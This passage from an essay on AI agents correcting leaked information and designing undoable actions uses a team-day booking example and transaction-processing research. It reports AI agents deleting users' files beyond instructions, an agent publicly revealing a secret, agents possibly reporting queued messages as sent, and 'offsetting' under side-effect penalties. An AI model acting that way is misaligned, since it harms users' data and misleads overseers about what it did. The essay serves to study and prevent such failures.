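A recipient who disputes the claim can submit the letter to the court under seal. The rule restricts how people use the information, which they can control, and doesn't require them to forget it. Requiring that would be pointless, given how bad jurors are at disregarding evidence they have already heard.

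The hall's price isn't personal data, and there is no lawsuit, so neither set of rules applies. But the assistant could model a request on Rule 26, asking the caterer to delete the email, not to use the figure, and to pass the same request to anyone it has forwarded the email to. The caterer wouldn't be obliged to comply unless its contract with the company covers confidential information.

### When a notice does harm

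A notice about the date is very unlikely to backfire, because people are meant to notice the date. A notice about a secret is riskier because it shows the recipient which part of the message was valuable. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the caterer has noticed the hall's price. A caterer who has noticed it will use it or pass it on 20% of the time, or 5% of the time if asked not to. If the assistant stays silent, the risk is 30% × 20% = 6%. If it sends a notice, the caterer will certainly look at the price, so the risk is 5%, which is slightly lower.

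If there is a 10% chance that the caterer has noticed the secret, staying silent carries a 2% risk and sending the notice carries a higher one. On these invented figures, the two risks are equal when that chance is 25%. The choice therefore depends mostly on whether the recipient has already taken in the secret. The caterer bought food because of the 14:40 email, so it evidently read the message with some care, which favours asking.

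The day after the email incident, Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, revealing that there was a secret. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft. Shapira and colleagues had chosen a fictional password, so nobody lost anything. If the password had been real, a candid account to the owner would have been useful, but posting the same account publicly would have been a further leak.

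Careful wording reduces the risk. Another part of Rule 26 requires a party that withholds a document as confidential to describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. A notice to the caterer can likewise refer to "the hall's figure in my 14:40 message" without repeating the amount. The notice should go only to the caterer, because a message to all fifteen would tell fourteen colleagues that the price was a secret.

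The user may have other reasons for not telling outsiders. The company might lose its discount if it admits to the hall that the price got out, and apologizing to the caterer might weaken its position on the €150. Or the user may simply be embarrassed. Article 19 of the GDPR allows exceptions only for impossibility and disproportionate effort, not for embarrassment or the risk of drawing attention.

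### Who should decide

The cancellation already authorizes the assistant to send outsiders a correction, but the user should normally decide whether to tell them anything more. A request about the price may do harm, and the user knows the hall and the caterer better than the assistant does. The assistant should explain the risks in a sentence or two and wait for the user's answer.

The price is the hall's secret, however, and under Rule 26 the side whose protection is at stake decides whether to recall a document. The hall can't decide that unless somebody tells it about the leak. This is a good argument for telling the hall, and the assistant should make it to the user. But the assistant shouldn't write to the hall behind the user's back, because it may have misunderstood what the user and the hall agreed, and because the user can be held to account for the choice in a way that the assistant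 can't.

The user has less freedom when personal data is involved. If the GDPR requires the company to inform the caterer, an employee who would rather not tell them can't waive that duty, and the assistant should refer the matter to whoever handles data protection at the company.

If the user decides not to notify someone, the assistant also shouldn't lie to that person. For example, if the user tells the assistant not to contact the caterer about the price, it can comply. If the caterer then asks whether the figure was confidential, the assistant can refer the question to the user, but it shouldn't say the figure wasn't confidential.

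Danger to somebody's health can justify fixing a mistake before reporting it. Suppose the assistant sent a caterer an allergy list that left out one colleague's nut allergy, and it can't reach the user before the caterer starts cooking. The assistant should correct the list at once and tell the user afterwards, because the error could put the colleague in hospital and the correction adds only one entry to a list the caterer already has.

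## Arranging actions so that they can be cancelled

By 16:40, €300 of the deposit and the only copy of the sign-up sheet were already lost because of how the assistant had chosen to do each job. If it had instead asked the hall to hold the date for a few hours, left the email as a draft and moved the sheet to an archive folder, it could have undone almost everything when told to "cancel that".

### Output that nobody can roll back

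A database can restore its old values, but it can't undo what it has already sent to the outside world. Engineers call this the output commit problem. For example, if a bank's computer fails halfway through a withdrawal, it can restore the customer's balance but can't take back banknotes the cash machine has already dispensed.

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted a program's actions by what the system has to do about them when a job fails:

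- *Unprotected*: the system needn't undo them, as with changes to a temporary file.
- *Protected*: the system can undo them and must, as with ordinary database updates.
- *Real*: nobody can undo them. Gray's examples are operating a cash dispenser and moving an airplane's wings.

In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, Gray added drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile.

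Gray's rule is that a system must defer real actions until the job commits, meaning that the job has finished and will no longer roll back. Until then, the system only lists the actions it will take. After the commit, it carries out each action on the list. Every entry has its own number, so if the computer crashes and starts the list again, it doesn't pay out the same cash twice.

*Transaction models (Chapter 4. Transaction processing book)* (2024), a blog summary of a textbook that Gray later co-wrote, traces the idea to Bjork and Davies. In the early 1970s they studied how large organisations contain errors and concluded that a system should contain an operation's effects for as long as somebody might need to revoke the operation.

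That rule handles a change of mind better than Gray's does. Gray's commit settles whether the work succeeded, and a bank withdrawal reaches that point within a second or two. He allowed for the operator cancelling a job, but the operator has only those seconds to do it. The assistant finished its work on the team day before 15:00, and the user changed their mind at 16:40. Gray recognised this problem in his example of a travel agent whose customer cancels a trip after the airline and hotel have confirmed, when the agent can only run compensating transactions. Holding output until commit therefore helps with cancellations only if the developer defines "commit" to include the user having had a chance to object.

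### Ways to keep an action open

The simplest method is to delay sending. The "undo send" button in some mail programs works by holding a message for a few seconds before sending it, and it cannot recall a message that has already been sent.

A draft also leaves time to cancel, but it stays unsent if nobody looks at it, whereas a delayed email goes out when the time is up. The assistant should therefore use a draft when an unwanted message would be worse than a missing one, and a delay when a missing message would be worse. The assistant can also prepare the new version of the planning page in a private copy, which leaves the shared page and its history unchanged.

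When the assistant has to change or remove something, it can save the earlier state first. Gray points out that accountants never alter the books. They mark an error and add a compensating entry, so the books remain a complete history. Similarly, the assistant can move the sign-up sheet to an archive folder, which tidies the workspace just as well as deleting it would.

For payments and bookings, the assistant can often place a hold. A hotel may reserve an amount on a guest's card and take the money only at checkout, and a hall may pencil in a date. Programmers use the same pattern under the name Try-Confirm-Cancel. Each service first reserves what the job needs, and the program then either confirms all the reservations or releases them. A hold is little burden to the user, but while it lasts the hall can't sell the date to anyone else. An assistant that reserved five halls and dropped four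 would give its user flexibility but could make the other four lose bookings.

Finally, the assistant can leave irreversible steps until last. If it had planned to delete the sheet only after the team day, cancelling at any point before then would have left the sheet intact. The assistant can't always choose the order. For example, the caterer can't quote before somebody tells it the date. If a job has two irreversible steps, only one can be last, so something may fail after the other has been carried out.

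### Copies the agent can reach

Saving the earlier state helps only if the saved copy survives, and two incidents from autumn 2026 ended differently for that reason. In both, an agent deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete. Neither involved a cancelled instruction, but a cancellation would have depended on the same copies.

In November the law professor William Baude asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law, and he later recovered the files through Dropbox. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, explains that Dropbox kept its own version history, which Claude could not alter. Synchronisation alone would not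 have saved the files, because it copies deletions as well as edits.

In September a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, the test environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to a location elsewhere on the computer. While clearing up, the agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them to the originals and deleted 48,218 live files. This took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which draws on the developer's Reddit post.

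The project had a Git repository, but the agent also deleted Git's stored contents. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the data to restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the file history is unrecoverable and that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

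Gray made the same point in 1981 with the story of Hansel and Gretel, who left a trail of crumbs to find their way back. A bird ate the crumbs, which he called the first log failure. He recommended keeping records on several devices that don't fail together. An AI agent adds another way for copies to fail together, because one mistaken command can delete everything the agent has permission to delete. The assistant should therefore be able to add files to the sign-up sheet's archive folder but not empty it. An instruction to leave the originals alone isn't a substitute for this restriction, because the developer had given that instruction.

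### Undo deadlines attached to each call

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Achalla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for a shell, a program for giving commands to a computer, that accepts ordinary language. The shell should let users undo a command long after it has run, because a language model may misread a request.

NaSh would change the real files at once and save the old versions in a separate layer. The user could then work normally for weeks and still undo one early command without undoing the later ones, as long as there was disk space. If the layer instead held each command's changes until the user accepted them, other programs couldn't see the changes in the meantime, and the user couldn't reverse them after accepting. NaSh could compare version numbers to warn that a later command had changed the same file, but it would have more trouble detecting that a program installed later depends on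 one that the user is about to remove.

Saving old versions doesn't work for a request to another company's server. For these requests, Gyawali and colleagues suggest that each service offer an undo routine alongside the ordinary one and include an "undo context" in every response, with the information needed to start the undo and any limits on it. A limit might be a deadline, or a rule that the service will reverse the action but not refund the payment. When one service calls others, it would combine their contexts, for example by passing on the earliest deadline.

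Gray had suggested part of this. In his scheme for long jobs, every step returns the name and details of the transaction that would compensate for it, and the system stores them in a log that users can read. If all else fails, he wrote, the compensation might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". NaSh adds the deadline, which is the part worth the most money on the team day.

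An assistant that combines the undo deadlines of several actions should also keep the separate deadlines. The printing order can be undone until 17:00 and the hall booking until 18:00, so the user can cancel both until 17:00. But if the assistant stored only that time, it might conclude at 17:10 that it was too late to cancel anything, and the user would lose €900 that the hall would still have refunded.

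The undo routines are a proposal, and a hall's booking site would have to write its own. Until services offer such routines, Gyawali and colleagues would have the shell ask the user before it contacts outside services. To avoid constant interruptions, the shell would postpone each such request, carry on with any work that doesn't depend on the result, and ask only when nothing else is left to do. For one data-analysis script, they estimate that the user would be asked once to cover four requests. An assistant arranging a team day could likewise prepare everything first and ask once.

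### Holding an agent's effects until commit

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, apply Gray's rule to AI agents. Their software sits between the agent and its tools, and an adapter for each tool declares what kind of effect it has. One of their examples is an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation:

1. The agent makes the three bookings immediately, because the software can cancel them later, if necessary for a fee.
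2. When the agent tries to send the email, the software holds it and tells the agent that the message is in a queue.
3. The agent finishes, and the software closes the list of effects. It rejects any later addition.
4. The software checks that no earlier work on the same bookings is still under way.
5. If everything succeeded, it sends the email. If the flight failed, it deletes the email and cancels the other bookings, starting with those that depend on the rest.

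Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks and made tool calls fail at random. At a failure rate of 30%, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving stray effects behind. Replaying the work from saved checkpoints did about as well, with 16 tasks (53%), while most of the other methods managed 0–7%. Atomix had a clearer advantage in a separate email test, where it stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

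Whether those 500 emails could be cancelled depended on the email tool being labelled correctly. If a developer labels an email tool reversible, the software sends the message at once, and people already disagree about the labels for many tools. An agent may also see that a message is queued and report that it was sent.

The larger problem for cancellation is when the commit happens. In the team day example, Atomix would have released the email as soon as the work was complete, long before the user changed their mind. Atomix can run an optional check, written by the developer, before it commits. Mohammadi and colleagues intend this check for testing whether the results make sense, but it could also wait for the user's approval or for a timer.

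An approval has to cover exactly what goes out. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, describes a system that holds back an agent's effects until it has recorded the decision to allow them in a tamper-evident log. While designing an experiment, Arslan found that the system could apply a person's approval of one proposal to another. Approval of a payment of 100 carried over to a payment of 1,000,000. The first fix left five other routes to the same error. On the team day, if the user approves a draft and the assistant then corrects the hall's price in it, the assistant should ask for approval again.

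Janus also has a separate class for irreversible effects that cannot be queued because they happen as soon as the tool runs. Software can hold an output only if it can intervene between the agent's request and the effect, which it cannot do with a phone call to the hall.

Few systems do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that carry information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 include any form of rollback, the rarest of the ten capabilities counted. Those 27 cover three different kinds of rollback, which are reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. The survey doesn't count the last kind separately but describes it as rarer still. It attributes this partly to agents not recording how to reverse an action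 when they take it, which leaves no record to use later. The benchmarks it reviews give full marks to an agent that makes a correct payment without recording how to reverse it.

These figures come from research papers, so commercial products may do better. Payment and booking companies have offered holds and refunds for decades, and an agent can use those without any research on rollback.

### What a delay buys

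Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 messages, users later cancel 2% of them, and half of those cancellations come within 30 seconds. Holding every message for 30 seconds would then stop 10 unwanted messages. If an unwanted message costs €5 to put right, the hold saves €50, so it is worthwhile as long as each delay costs less than five cents on average, and for most messages a delay costs nothing.

Longer holds stop more messages, but each additional one costs far more waiting. The table assumes that 13 of the 20 cancellations arrive within ten minutes, 16 within an hour and all 20 within a day:

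| Hold | Unwanted messages stopped | Total waiting | Extra waiting per extra message stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 | 8 hours | 50 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 13 | 167 hours | 53 hours |
| 1 hour | 16 | 1,000 hours | 278 hours |
| 1 day | 20 | 24,000 hours | 5,750 hours |

Extending the hold from 30 seconds to an hour saves another €30, so it is worthwhile only if the longer wait costs less than three cents a message. That might be true of a newsletter but not of a reply to a customer. It makes more sense to hold only some messages for longer. If 100 of the 1,000 messages go to outsiders and account for half of the later cancellations, holding only those for an hour stops three of the six additional messages while delaying 100 messages instead of 1,000. Messages written at night can wait until morning, since nobody would have read them sooner.

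All these figures apply only when somebody is watching. A person who presses "send" is still looking at the screen and often notices the wrong attachment within seconds. A user who has delegated the email hasn't seen it, so a 30-second hold will usually end before anyone reads it, and it would have made no difference to the 14:40 email. When an agent is sending, the hold has to start when the user gets a preview and last long enough for them to read it.

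A hold can also do harm:

- If the message is urgent, people may act before it arrives. A caterer who is about to start cooking needs the corrected allergy list now.
- If the action has a deadline, the hold can use up the time. An assistant that delays everything by 30 seconds and gives up the hall at 17:59:45 loses €900.
- If other people are relying on old information, silence costs them something. A colleague may book a train for the old date while the new one sits in a queue.
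- If the agent goes on working, its later steps may assume that the held message has gone out.

For these reasons, an assistant shouldn't apply its usual delay to repairs. Waiting protects nobody once the user has confirmed that they want to give up the hall.

### Plans that can be abandoned midway

Researchers who worry about far more powerful AI have also studied this problem. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) calls a plan abortable if someone can readily switch it to having very little net impact on the world. In his example, an AI told to paint a car pink builds self-copying nanomachines to do it. Pressing a shutdown button stops the AI but not necessarily the nanomachines. In an abortable plan, the AI designs them from the start so that one instruction makes every copy quietly destroy itself.

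The printing order raises the same problem as the nanomachines on a smaller scale. If the user had switched the assistant off at 16:40, the order would still have gone out at 17:00, because the queue runs without the assistant. An assistant can prevent this by making its queued jobs lapse unless it renews them. The order would then go out at 17:00 only if the assistant confirmed it at 16:55, so switching the assistant off would also stop the printing. Some jobs, such as a repeat prescription, need to go ahead even if the assistant is switched off.

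Abortability has a price, since the easiest plan to abandon is often slower or dearer than the best one. An AI would choose it only if something in its goals favoured it. One candidate is a penalty on side effects, and Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a way to calculate one in 2018, called relative reachability. It measures how many possible states of the world an action has put out of reach, in comparison with a baseline:

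penalty = average over all states *x* of max(0, R(baseline, *x*) − R(now, *x*))

R(*s*, *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already at *x*, decreases as the number of steps needed increases, and is 0 if the agent can never reach *x*.

If only two things can vary, whether the sign-up sheet exists and which of two dates is on the planning page, there are four possible states. In a simple version of the measure, the penalty is the fraction of these states that an action makes unreachable. Editing the page leaves all four reachable, so the penalty is 0. Deleting the sheet makes the two states that contain it unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Archiving the sheet has a penalty of 0, so an assistant with this penalty would archive it rather than delete it, even without a rule about deletion. This version treats all states alike,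 so deleting a sheet that nobody needs gets the same penalty as deleting the only copy of a contract.

The baseline causes a problem when the user cancels. Krakovna and colleagues considered comparing the present with a world in which the agent had done nothing since the start. A remedy makes the two more alike and so lowers the penalty, which is what a user who has cancelled wants. But undoing work that the user still wants also lowers the penalty. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. After earning the reward, the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt, because without the agent the vase would have broken. They call this offsetting.

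To prevent it, they compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent then gains nothing by putting the vase back, but it also gains nothing by repairing its own damage, and can even be penalised for a remedy. At 16:40 the user could still hold the event in the new hall. Giving up the booking may make that impossible, so the assistant is penalised for it. The assistant is not penalised for doing nothing, even at 18:00, because the refund would also have expired in the comparison world. It is penalised for sending a correction email, because that can't be unsent either. If the penalty is strong enough, the assistant would acknowledge the cancellation and not try to recover the €900.

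One solution is to change the baseline when an instruction is cancelled. While an instruction stands, the assistant compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it has no reason to undo wanted work. After a cancellation, it compares the effects of the withdrawn instruction with a world in which it never acted, so repairs lower the penalty. The assistant therefore has to know which instruction caused each effect, and a log that records the instruction behind every action already provides this information.

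### The team day, arranged differently

Suppose the assistant had taken these precautions. At 14:30 it asks the hall for a free hold until 18:00, and the hall agrees. It drafts the email and the new planning page, archives the sign-up sheet, and queues the printing order so that it lapses unless the user approves it. At 14:50 it writes: "The hall is holding the date until 18:00 and the email is ready. Shall I pay the €1,200 deposit and send the email? You can cancel everything for free until you approve."

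The table compares three versions of the afternoon, all with a cancellation at 16:40. In the last one the hall insists on a deposit at 14:30, and the user approves the email and the planning page at 15:30, so both go out:

| Effect | As it happened | With a hold and drafts | With a deposit and an early approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | €300 lost | Nothing lost | €300 lost |
| Planning page | Date corrected, but the history shows the change | Never changed | Date corrected, but the history shows the change |
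| Email | 15 corrections, and the caterer asks for €150 | Draft deleted | 15 corrections, and perhaps the caterer's €150 |
| Hall's price | The caterer knows it | Nobody has seen it | The caterer knows it |
| Sign-up sheet | Gone, with a partial new list | Moved back | Moved back |
| Printing order | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Only the archived sheet helps in every case. The drafts protect the user only until the user approves them. A user who approves them at 15:30 and cancels at 16:40 has had a fair chance to object.

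If the user doesn't cancel, the precautions mean that colleagues hear about the new date later and the user has one more message to answer. If no answer comes, the assistant should pay the deposit at about 17:45, since the user asked for the hall and hasn't withdrawn the request. Paying late does no harm here, because after 18:00 the hall keeps the whole deposit no matter when the assistant paid it.

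If the hall refuses a free hold, waiting to book is usually a bad idea. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user changes their mind before 18:00. Waiting then saves 10% × €300 = €30 on average. But if another customer takes the hall in the meantime, a replacement costs about €1,700 more, which the user would have to pay in the 90% of cases where they still want a hall. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of losing the hall is below about 2%. On a popular date, the assistant should pay the deposit at 14:30 and tell the user the hall's cancellation terms straight away.
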